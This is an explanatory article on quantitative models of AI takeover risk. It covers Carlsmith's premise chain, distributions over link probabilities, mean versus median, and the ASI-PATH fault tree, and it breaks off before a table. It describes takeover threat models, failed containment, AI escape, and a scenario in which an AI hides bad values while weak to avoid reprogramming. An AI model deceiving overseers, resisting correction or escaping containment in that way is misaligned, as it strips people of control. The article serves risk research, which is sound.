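# Probability models of AI takeover that replace single estimates with distributions

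## Premise chains for AI takeover and the estimates they start from

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems would gain power that people never meant them to have, until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost control of its future. This has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Forecasters usually break the event into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Some modellers go further and replace each single probability with a spread of possible values, or replace the list of steps with a network of causes.

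Most of these models take their steps from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His definition of takeover covers the combined power-seeking of many systems, not only that of a single dominant one, and it doesn't require violence or extinction. He notes that a system could gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by selling useful services. The definition excludes a dictator who rules with the help of obedient AI and a deliberate human decision to share power with machines.

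### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The usual notation is P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A". The chain rule uses it to find the probability that both events happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose a traveller's first train is late on 20% of days, and she misses her connection on half of those days. The probability that the train is late and she misses her connection is 20% × 50%, or 10%. The second number must be the probability that she misses her connection given that the train is late. If she also misses 5% of her connections on days when the train is on time, she misses 14% overall, and multiplying 20% by 14% would give 2.8% instead of 10%.

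The rule extends to any number of steps, as long as each probability takes all the earlier steps as given. A premise chain applies the rule to AI takeover by listing steps, called links, that must all happen and giving each a probability conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability. The multiplication is easy, but the probabilities are harder to judge, because someone estimating the fifth has to imagine a world in which the first four steps have already happened, and that world may be very different from the present one.

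### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which have three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, meaning those models represent with reasonable accuracy what the system could do by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings. An APS system does not need human-level skill at everything.

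All six premises carry the deadline of 2070, and each assumes the ones above it.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
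| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. The fifth premise already describes a complete takeover. The sixth adds the value judgement that losing human control would drastically reduce how good the future could be. Carlsmith says he has not thought very much about this last premise.

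Carlsmith explains some of his estimates more fully than others. The 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for in the report. For the second premise, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many of the tasks people want done, but he leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do them instead.

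He had the most trouble with the third premise, which compares two difficulties he was unsure of. Developers may find it fairly easy to train away the tendency to seek power, at least while they keep some control over what a system can do after deployment. A dangerous system also has to look attractive to deploy. Testing should often prevent that, unless the system hides its aims or the profits tempt somebody to take the risk.

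The fourth premise is much more likely if the third holds, because people are then probably building dangerous systems that some of them want to use. Carlsmith still gives a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false, since he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings first, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident.

The fifth premise is that people fail to stop the damage from growing into full disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of the end of human control. The first disasters might lead to laws, product recalls, international agreements or outright bans. But Carlsmith thinks a world that has already let things go so far is in serious trouble, and he gives this premise a probability of 40%.

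In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith compresses the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The probability of the premise about the difficulty of alignment (building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways) drops from 40% to 35%. Its wording barely changes, but the estimate is lower because the shorter chain no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying.

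Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he put low and high values into every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not satisfy every premise. The possibility of such takeovers is one of several objections to treating takeover as a chain. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reported that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put the probability of the whole chain at 1%.

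In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his estimate of the risk by 2070 to above 10%. The note has no new values for the six premises, so the 2021 figures are still his only estimates for each one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future, but he gave no deadline and did not break the estimate into premises.

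### From one number to a distribution

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% shows that the estimate is unstable, but not how plausible the values in between are. Working that out requires a probability distribution for each premise in the chain.

A probability is a single number for how likely an event is, while a distribution over probabilities spreads weight across many such numbers. Suppose two people each give a 50% probability of heads on the next toss of a coin. One has tossed the coin ten thousand times and is nearly certain that the chance of heads is close to 50%. The other has just picked up a bent coin and thinks any chance from 10% to 90% is about equally plausible. They should accept the same bets on a single toss, but the second person would learn a great deal from a hundred tosses and the first would learn almost nothing.

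A distribution over what a probability should be is called a second-order distribution. Modellers of AI risk often build one from expert estimates, which vary unusually widely. Two experts may well give 15% and 80% for the same event, a gap that would be rare between two weather forecasters, according to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, an article from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. The project calls this extra layer of uncertainty meta-uncertainty. Its model separates disagreement among experts from first-order uncertainty about whether the event will happen.

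However, the spread of expert answers is only a proxy for uncertainty. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are imprecise enough that two people who disagree about one may be interpreting it differently. When that happens, some of the spread comes from the wording of the premise rather than disagreement about AI.

Once every link has a distribution, the modeller needs a way to multiply them. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation:

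1. Choose a distribution for each link, from survey answers or from judgement.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the drawn values to get one joint probability.
4. Record it, and repeat the draw thousands of times.
5. Examine the whole collection of results: the average, the middle value, and how many fall below or above some level of interest.

In an invented example, one draw for the six premises is 50%, 90%, 30%, 70%, 20% and 95%, which gives a joint probability of 1.8%. The next draw is 80%, 85%, 60%, 75%, 65% and 97%, which gives 19.3%. After ten thousand draws, the modeller can see how the joint probability varies.

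In the second step, the simplest program draws each link's value independently, so a high value on one link does not make a high value on the next more likely. People's opinions may not be independent in this way, since someone who thinks alignment is very hard may also doubt that anyone could contain the resulting systems. A simulation that leaves out this dependence between links will usually understate how far apart the extreme results lie. Carlsmith's own rough simulation narrowed his range of 1% to 40% a little, and he said that it missed some correlations.

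A simulation of this kind deals with parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model. It is built on the assumption that the six premises are the right ones and that all of them must hold. Doubt about that assumption is structural uncertainty, which more random draws don't reduce. Modellers who want to examine the structure usually start with one of three kinds of diagram.

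In an influence diagram, nodes stand for variables or decisions, and arrows show what affects what. The diagram can be useful before anyone has put in a number. Programs such as Analytica, which the MTAIR project used, can attach distributions to the nodes and carry the uncertainty through to the result.

In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. This table can include probabilities that a premise chain leaves out, such as the chance that a dangerous system is deployed even when incentives are weak.

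A fault tree starts from a failure and traces it back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate requires all of its inputs, while an OR gate requires only one. A premise chain is a fault tree with a single AND gate. Adding an alternative route to failure through an OR gate can only raise the total probability of failure. For example, two independent routes with a probability of 10% each give a total of 19%.

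### The two prize contests

Some of the best-known attempts to put distributions on Carlsmith's premises began as entries to a prize contest. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that would change its views on AI. The fund put the probability that humanity would go extinct, or lose most of its future potential, because it lost control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 15%, on condition that someone develops AGI by 2070. As a guide to AGI, the announcement described a world in which computer programs can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Anyone whose published analysis moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would win the full $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing its estimates of when AGI would arrive.

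The 15% was Nick Beckstead's personal estimate. Beckstead, then at the fund, described such figures as fair betting odds rather than the output of a model. He was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis but thought its final number might be somewhat low.

Part of the gap between 15% and 5% comes from differences between the questions. Carlsmith's 5% allows for the possibility that nobody manages to build APS systems by 2070. Dividing it by 65%, his probability for the first premise, removes that possibility and gives about 8%, just above the fund's lower threshold. This comparison treats APS systems and AGI as roughly the same thing, which is not quite right. The fund also set no deadline for the catastrophe itself. Bates points out both differences in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest entry that simulates the six premises. He adds that Carlsmith's chain does not separate loss of control from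 the misuse of AI by people. That seems to be a misreading, because a footnote in Carlsmith's report excludes scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong human actors.

The contest was due to run until 23 December 2022, but FTX collapsed first. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, according to a news summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). Beckstead then added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

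Open Philanthropy revived the idea in March 2023 on a smaller scale, with $225,000 for six prizes. The rules, in Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, kept the question about catastrophe almost unchanged and admitted any work first published since 23 September 2022, so that people who had started an entry for the Future Fund could still use it. The judges were foundation staff whose answers to the question already ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay could earn credit for changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution even if the judge's central estimate stayed the same, a rule that suited models of uncertainty.

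The contest drew 135 submissions, and Alex Bates's essay won one of the two third prizes, worth $25,000 (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Bates had posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, and other writers mostly know the simulation by that name. Toby Pilditch's essay on uncertainty and structure, which the funding site Manifund lists under the same contest, is not among the winners, and neither is the MTAIR project's model. The judges did not endorse every argument in the essays they chose, and Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel choosing a different set of six winners. The judges found Froolow's essay useful to think with, but the prize does not show that they agreed with its estimate.

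## What happens to a product of probabilities when its factors are uncertain

Suppose a chain has six premises, each with a probability of 60%. Their joint probability is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Now suppose the modeller is unsure about every premise and thinks its probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average for each premise is still 60%. Assume for now that the premises are independent. This invented example is small enough to calculate exactly, without a Monte Carlo simulation.

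Six links that can each be 30% or 90% make 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations. The joint probability depends only on how many links are at 90%. If none are, it is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, and each link that switches from 30% to 90% triples it.

| Links at 90% | Combinations | Joint probability | Contribution to the mean, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.22% | 0.02 |
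| 2 | 15 | 0.66% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.97% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.90% | 1.38 |
| 5 | 6 | 17.7% | 1.66 |
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% | 0.83 |

The mean is the sum of all 64 results divided by 64. Multiplying out (0.3 + 0.9)⁶ gives the same 64 products added together, so their sum is 1.2⁶. The mean is therefore 1.2⁶ / 64, which equals (1.2 / 2)⁶, or 0.6⁶. That is the original 4.7%, so the uncertainty has not changed the mean.

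The median of the 64 results is about 2.0%, because the 32nd and 33rd in order of size are both 1.97%. The lowest 22 results have at most two high links, and the next 20 are all 1.97%. Those 42 results, or 66% of the total, are below the mean.

The median falls because lowering a link reduces the product by a larger factor than raising a link by the same amount increases it. Lowering a link from 60% to 30% halves the joint probability, while raising one from 60% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.5. One change of each kind leaves 75% of the original product. A combination with three low and three high links has three such pairs, which leaves 0.75³, or 42%, of the original 4.7%. The results are skewed. Most are small, and the seven combinations with at least five high links account for more than half of the mean.

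In a short chain, the median of the product can be higher than the mean if the uncertainty has another shape. Suppose each of six independent links has a 90% chance of being 66% and a 10% chance of being 6%. The mean of each link is again 60%, and the mean of the product is again 4.7%. But all six links have the higher value 53% of the time, so the median of the product is 0.66⁶, or 8.3%. With enough links of this kind, the median would drop below the mean.

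### When the links move together

The mean stayed at 4.7% only because the links were independent. For any two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is the mean of (x − E[x])(y − E[y]). It is positive when x and y tend to be high together and low together. If the links are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Applying the rule to one link after another shows that this holds for a chain of independent links of any length.

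Now suppose two links always share the same value. Both are 0.3 above their mean or both are 0.3 below it, so their covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the mean of their product rises from 36% to 45%. If all six links move together, the joint probability is either 0.07% or 53.1%, with a mean of 26.6%. This is more than five times the mean for independent links, although each link is still equally likely to be 30% or 90%.

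Much weaker dependence also raises the mean. If the links move together in one case out of five and are independent in the other four, the mean is 9.1%, nearly double the original. Dependence can also lower the mean. If three links were always high and the other three low, the product would be 2.0% every time.

A premise chain accounts for dependence between its steps only if the forecaster estimates each probability as if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose each of the six steps has a probability of 90% if AI systems are inherently hard to control and 30% if they are not, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The first step then has a probability of 60%. If it happens, the probability that AI systems are hard to control rises from 50% to 75%. The second step now has a probability of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, which is 75%.

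Each step that occurs is further evidence that the next will too, so the six conditional probabilities rise from about 60% to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Their product is 26.6%. A forecaster who updates this way gets the right answer from six single numbers, with no covariance term. A forecaster who answers 60% every time ignores the evidence from the earlier steps. Drawing each step independently in a simulation, when the steps share a cause, is the same mistake.

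### When survival needs six things to go right

So far, takeover has required six things to happen. Suppose instead that survival requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 30% or 90%, so a single failure causes catastrophe. The 64 combinations have the same products as before, but these are now probabilities of survival. Their mean is 4.7% and their median is 2.0%, so the probability of catastrophe has a mean of 95.3% and a median of about 98%.

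If we look only at medians, uncertainty seems to cut the risk from 4.7% to 2.0% in the first version and raise it from 95.3% to 98% in the second. The mean does not change in either version. Dependence between the links also has opposite effects on the risk in the two versions. In the second, when all six links move together, the mean probability of survival rises to 26.6%, and the mean risk of catastrophe falls to 73.4%.

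Rewording the premises does not produce this reversal. If we replace each premise of the original chain with its negation, takeover happens only when all six negations are false, and the calculation gives the same 64 results. The reversal depends on whether takeover or survival requires every step to succeed, a question about the world that writers on AI risk dispute.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

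The mean of a distribution of probabilities is the probability to act on when a decision depends on whether a single event will happen. The median is the value that half of the results fall below, which makes it useful for describing a typical result.

The geometric mean of odds is mainly a way to merge several people's forecasts into one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To find the geometric mean, a forecaster converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, while the ordinary mean of the probabilities is 5.5%.

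Forecasters disagree about how best to combine forecasts. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for experts who have each weighed all the considerations, since it beat both the mean and the median in two large comparisons with real outcomes. The same guidance recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and suggests the median when some forecasts are badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed.

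The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean. One of its arguments uses three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a probability of one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each one 32.5%, which leaves 2.5% of the probability unaccounted for. A commenter replied that a forecaster could rescale the three numbers to add up to 100%. But then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

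Other comments on the essay describe cases in which the ordinary mean does badly. If nine people give a lottery ticket one chance in 100 million and a tenth person gives it one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred, and the ticket looks like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same evidence unfold but stop at different times. The geometric mean of odds did better than the ordinary mean because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more.

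These arguments all concern merging different people's forecasts, whereas each of the 64 results in the six-link example is the joint probability under one assumption about the links. The assumptions are mutually exclusive, and the modeller has already given each a weight of one in 64. Both sides of the dispute recommend the ordinary mean for a case like this. The geometric mean of odds over the 64 results is 2.0%, close to the median, and is too low to use as the probability of the event. The same caution applies when a simulation reports such a figure as its headline result, as Froolow's does with 1.6%.

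The result of using the geometric mean of odds also depends on whether the modeller merges the estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose two experts give 30% and 90% for each of the six links. Merging their answers first gives 66% per link, and multiplying the six links gives 8.5%. Multiplying first, for all 64 combinations of their answers, and then merging the products gives 2.0%. The ordinary mean gives 4.7% in either order if the links are independent.

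The geometric mean of odds also responds very little to dependence between links. If one expert says 30% for every link and the other says 90% for every link, their joint probabilities are 0.07% and 53.1%. The geometric mean of odds is then 2.8%, only slightly higher than the 2.0% for independent links, while the ordinary mean rises from 4.7% to 26.6%.

### Why a single bet uses the mean

A ticket that pays $100 if all six steps happen is worth $100 × p on average, where p is the joint probability. A seller who does not know which of the 64 combinations is true has to average over them, which makes the ticket worth $4.67. If she sells it for $1.97, the price based on the median, she should expect to lose $2.70 per sale. The ticket is worth no more than $1.97 in two out of three combinations, but it is worth so much more in the others that she loses money on average.

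In *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper for a 1987 workshop, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) stated the rule in general terms. He argued that a person's probability for an event must equal the mean of their second-order distribution. If the two differ, a clever opponent can profit by trading on the difference. Kyburg also showed that the two layers of probability combine into one joint distribution over the possible probabilities and events, and that keeping the layers separate doesn't change a decision based on expected value.

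Judea Pearl reached a similar conclusion in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), using a two-stage lottery in which nature picks a coin from an urn of differently weighted coins and then tosses it once. Pearl pointed out that a rational person bets on that toss exactly as they would bet on a single coin with the average weighting. A takeover that permanently ended human control would be a single toss in this sense, because nobody could repeat it to find out which coin nature had picked.

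The same reasoning applies to any decision in which the expected loss is proportional to the probability, such as whether to pay for a safety measure with a fixed cost. When the expected loss is not proportional, or the question is about many events at once, the mean probability alone is not enough.

The best-known example from astronomy is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examines how surprising it is that the universe looks empty when standard estimates predict many civilisations. Its toy model multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2 with an average of 0.1, to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Multiplying the averages gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the nine factors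 at random, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the chance of finding none is very different because every star shares the same unknown factors. If the true chance per star is far below one in a billion, it is that low for every star in the galaxy, so the galaxy probably has no civilisations despite its many stars.

The six-link example would behave in the same way if there were many planets. Suppose 50 planets have the same chance of takeover and, given that chance, their outcomes are independent. If the chance is fixed at 4.7%, the probability that all 50 avoid takeover is 9%. If the chance is uncertain because each link could be 30% or 90%, that probability is 39%, although the average number of takeovers is 2.3 either way. For one planet, the probability of avoiding takeover is 95.3% in both cases. Froolow borrowed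 the method of Sandberg and colleagues, but the worldview prize question was about one planet.

### When the whole distribution matters

The person with the bent coin had far more left to learn than the person with the well-tested coin. For Pearl, this is what it means to be uncertain about a probability. The uncertain person knows of facts that may well be true and would change the probability.

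His example, which he took from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, is a football team whose chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players are promised a bonus. The chance ranges from 40% to 70%, with an average of 53% and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 7.8 percentage points. A fan then hears that the star will play and that rain is forecast. The average rises to about 56%, and the standard deviation shrinks to 6.3 points because less remains unknown.

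The six-link example shows how much such knowledge is worth. Suppose a government could eliminate the risk of takeover with a precaution whose cost it considers as bad as a 5% chance of takeover. Without it, the average risk is 4.7%, so the precaution is not quite worth buying. If researchers could first discover the true probability of every link, the government would buy the precaution only in the 22 combinations where the risk is above 5%. Its average loss, from both the precaution and the remaining risk, would fall to the equivalent of a 2.5% chance of takeover, before the cost of the research.

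Learning about a single link would help too. If that link turns out to be 90%, the joint probability rises to 7.0% and the government buys the precaution. If it turns out to be 30%, the joint probability drops to 2.3% and the government does not. The average cost is then 3.7. But if everyone already knew that each link was exactly 60%, no research on the links could improve the decision. The single estimate is 4.7% in all of these situations, so a funder choosing research projects has good reason to want the whole distribution. The distribution also helps a government that would plan differently for low-risk and high-risk worlds.

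However, the spread of a distribution depends on which facts the modeller counts as things that people could learn. Pearl credits de Finetti with warning that a careful choice of facts can produce almost any spread without changing the mean. Someone who knew the exact speed and angle of a tossed coin would give heads a probability of 0% or 100%, but most people feel confident saying 50% because they don't expect to learn such details.

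The statement that there is a 66% chance of living in a world where the risk is below 4.7% has a clear meaning only if the modeller can name the facts that would make a factor 30% or 90%. A distribution built from expert answers usually comes without a list of such facts, so its spread may overstate or understate how much anyone could learn by studying the question.

Pearl and Kyburg both conclude that second-order probabilities add nothing in principle to an ordinary probability model. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) makes the same point by describing a higher-order probability as a conditional expectation derived entirely from the original model. In the example with the shared cause, the 30% and the 90% are the probabilities of a step conditional on whether AI systems are hard to control. A modeller can therefore replace a second-order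 distribution with a larger model that includes the missing facts. This is difficult for takeover because nobody has a complete list of those facts.

### Widening a logit-normal distribution

Real models usually give each link a continuous range of values rather than just two. Modellers often use the logit-normal distribution, in which the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) follow a bell curve. This keeps every probability between 0% and 100%. The modeller chooses the bell curve's centre and standard deviation, and the centre alone determines the median probability.

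Suppose a link has a median probability of 60%. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4, or about 0.41. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, moving up one standard deviation raises the probability to 80%, and moving down one lowers it to 36%. The two steps are equal in log-odds, but the downward step is larger in probability because values near 100% have less room to rise. The mean is therefore 58.3%, slightly below the median. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean is 56.1%.

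The effect moves each link's mean from its median towards 50%. A link with a median of 40% has a mean of 41.7% at a standard deviation of 1 and 43.9% at 2, while a link with a median of 50% also has a mean of 50%. In a chain like Carlsmith's, with some estimates above 50% and others below, the shifts partly cancel. When all six links have a median of 60%, all the shifts lower the product, and its mean falls from 4.7% to 3.9% at a standard deviation of 1 and to 3.1% at 2, even though the links are independent.

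The mean of the product falls because widening each link's distribution around a fixed median lowers that link's mean. This is consistent with the covariance identity, by which the mean of the product is the product of the means. To keep the mean of each link at 60% with a standard deviation of 2, the modeller would have to raise its median to about 66%, and the mean of the product would then stay at 4.7%.

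Which of the two to hold fixed depends on what the expert meant by 60%. If it was the probability at which the expert would bet, it already includes their uncertainty, so the modeller should treat it as a mean.

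## An early fault tree for takeover by a self-improving AI

The calculations so far varied the numbers assigned to a fixed list of steps. In 2016, five years before Carlsmith's report, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which examines the steps themselves in a fault tree called ASI-PATH, without assigning numbers. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

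Fault trees come from engineering. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety was the first to use them on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways their equipment might fail, but nobody has such a list for AI, so Barrett and Baum took the events in their tree from the published literature and added a box for "other" in several places.

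The scenario starts when people create a seed AI, an AI that can improve its own hardware or software. Through recursive self-improvement, each version makes a better one until the AI reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI). This climb is called a takeoff. The ASI then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

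In their ASI-PATH model, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to an ASI is not a catastrophe in itself. Half of the model's main conditions are about whether an ASI that could dominate the world would do harm. Carlsmith leaves the question of whether losing control would be a catastrophe to his last premise.

### From the top event down

The top event is that an ASI causes a global catastrophe. An AND gate below it joins two conditions: the ASI gains decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of these rests on three more conditions, again through an AND gate, so a catastrophe requires all six:

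1. A self-improving AI can become superintelligent.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Down to this level, ASI-PATH is a premise chain. The OR gates are further down.

People could create a seed AI through a new design, whole brain emulation or some other method, and any one of these would be enough. A new design could be an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist in AI research that is worse than people at most other things, or a system based partly on the brain. Whole brain emulation has its own AND gate, because researchers would have to scan a human brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model as a simulation.

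The containment branch covers every measure that could keep the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One part deals with limits on takeoff. These can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft takeoff, which is slow enough that they could. The other part deals with containing an AI that is already superintelligent, which fails if the developers use no containment or if the AI escapes.

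The paper first says that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" if superintelligence containment fails, but then restates the condition with "and". The "and" version fits the paper's definition better, because an AI that takes off but stays contained has not gained an advantage. If each part had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

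The branch on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe is the most detailed. Developers might prove mathematically before launch that the goals will stay safe, train the AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, or try something else. One successful attempt should be enough, so the branch requires all three kinds to fail. Each can fail in any of five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a fault, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these failures can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom of the branch.

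Some of these events depend on other parts of the tree. Training the AI during takeoff is possible only if the takeoff is soft, so a hard takeoff makes both containment and safe goals less likely. Estimates of the fourth condition have to account for how the third came about.

### Probabilities for an AND branch and an OR branch

An AND branch follows the chain rule. For whole brain emulation, this gives

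P(emulation) = P(scan) × P(model | scan) × P(simulation | scan and model)

With invented values of 50%, 60% and 70%, this gives 21%.

For an OR branch, it is easier to calculate the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1. If a, b and c are the probabilities of three independent routes to a seed AI, then

P(seed AI) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Suppose a new design has a 40% probability of success, whole brain emulation 21% and all other routes 5%. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.60 × 0.79 × 0.95, or 55%. Adding the three probabilities would give 66%, which is too high because it counts cases where multiple routes succeed more than once.

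When events tend to happen together, an AND branch becomes more likely and an OR branch less likely, as in the two versions of the six-link example. If the two less likely routes succeeded only when a new design also succeeded, the chance of a seed AI would be 40%.

All of these numbers are invented because the paper has no probabilities. Each event in ASI-PATH either happens or does not. Barrett and Baum thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research, which they left to future work.

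A companion chapter, Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, describes how a modeller could turn expert judgements into a distribution. One option is a beta distribution, a flexible curve for a quantity between 0 and 1. Each expert states a judgement as if it were a number of successes in a number of trials, and the modeller adds these together. If one expert's judgement is equivalent to 2 successes in 10 trials and another's to 40 in 100, the pooled estimate is 42 in 110, or 38%. More confident experts state more trials, so their judgements count for more, and the modeller can also give extra weight to experts who seem more credible. The chapter warns against pooling experts who start from different fundamental assumptions, because the merged figure hides what they disagree about.

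### Where people can intervene

ASI-PATH adds an influence diagram to the fault tree, with arrows from five possible interventions to the events they could affect:

- Review boards could stop risky projects from creating a seed AI or require developers to use containment.
- Funding and encouragement for safety research could make any of the 30 goal-safety failures less likely.
- Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, could help people keep up during a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff would be too fast for this to help.
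- Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI, could prevent an ASI from escaping.
- Enforcement by other AIs could do the same.

Review boards have a separate arrow to each route to a seed AI because review may work better on some routes than others. A large project to imitate the brain would be easier to supervise than an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. In the invented example, a board that completely blocked whole brain emulation would cut the chance of a seed AI only from 55% to 43%, while one that blocked new designs would cut it to 25%. A chain with a single premise for creating a seed AI could use either total but would not show why they differ.

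### Gates that could be AND or OR

Barrett and Baum also drew a version of the goal-safety branch based on specific safety measures. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and anything else that might help. They could also take measures during takeoff. The paper marks two gates in this version "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or all would be needed.

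This is structural uncertainty, and the paper suggests treating it much like uncertainty about a number, by giving each combination of gates a probability. Suppose each built-in measure has a 30% chance of failing, the measures taken during takeoff have a 50% chance, and all the failures are independent. These invented values give very different results depending on the gates:

| Built-in measures | Built-in measures and measures during takeoff | Chance that human attempts fail |
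|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Either is enough | 0.4% |
| All four are necessary | Either is enough | 38% |
| Any one is enough | Both are necessary | 50% |
| All four are necessary | Both are necessary | 88% |

If the four combinations are equally likely, the average is 44%. Every row uses the same inputs, so better estimates of how often each measure fails would not show which row is right.

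### Two experts and one tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) first put numbers on ASI-PATH in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper compares the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had published criticisms of the book. They disagreed about three things, each corresponding to one of the six conditions.

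Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether an AI could hide bad values until it is too strong to contain. Bostrom thinks such an AI might behave well while it is weak, to avoid being reprogrammed, and turn on people once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks an AI below human level could not keep up the deception, so people would notice its bad values in time to contain it.

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom thinks it is very hard, and that simple goals such as calculating digits of pi would be easier to build in. Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard for systems that already learn complex things.

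Bostrom and Goertzel differ on whether an AI would make its own goals safe. Bostrom argues that it would protect its current goals, since a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, which people might be able to accept.

Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities and added weights for how plausible they found each side. The last column combines the two.

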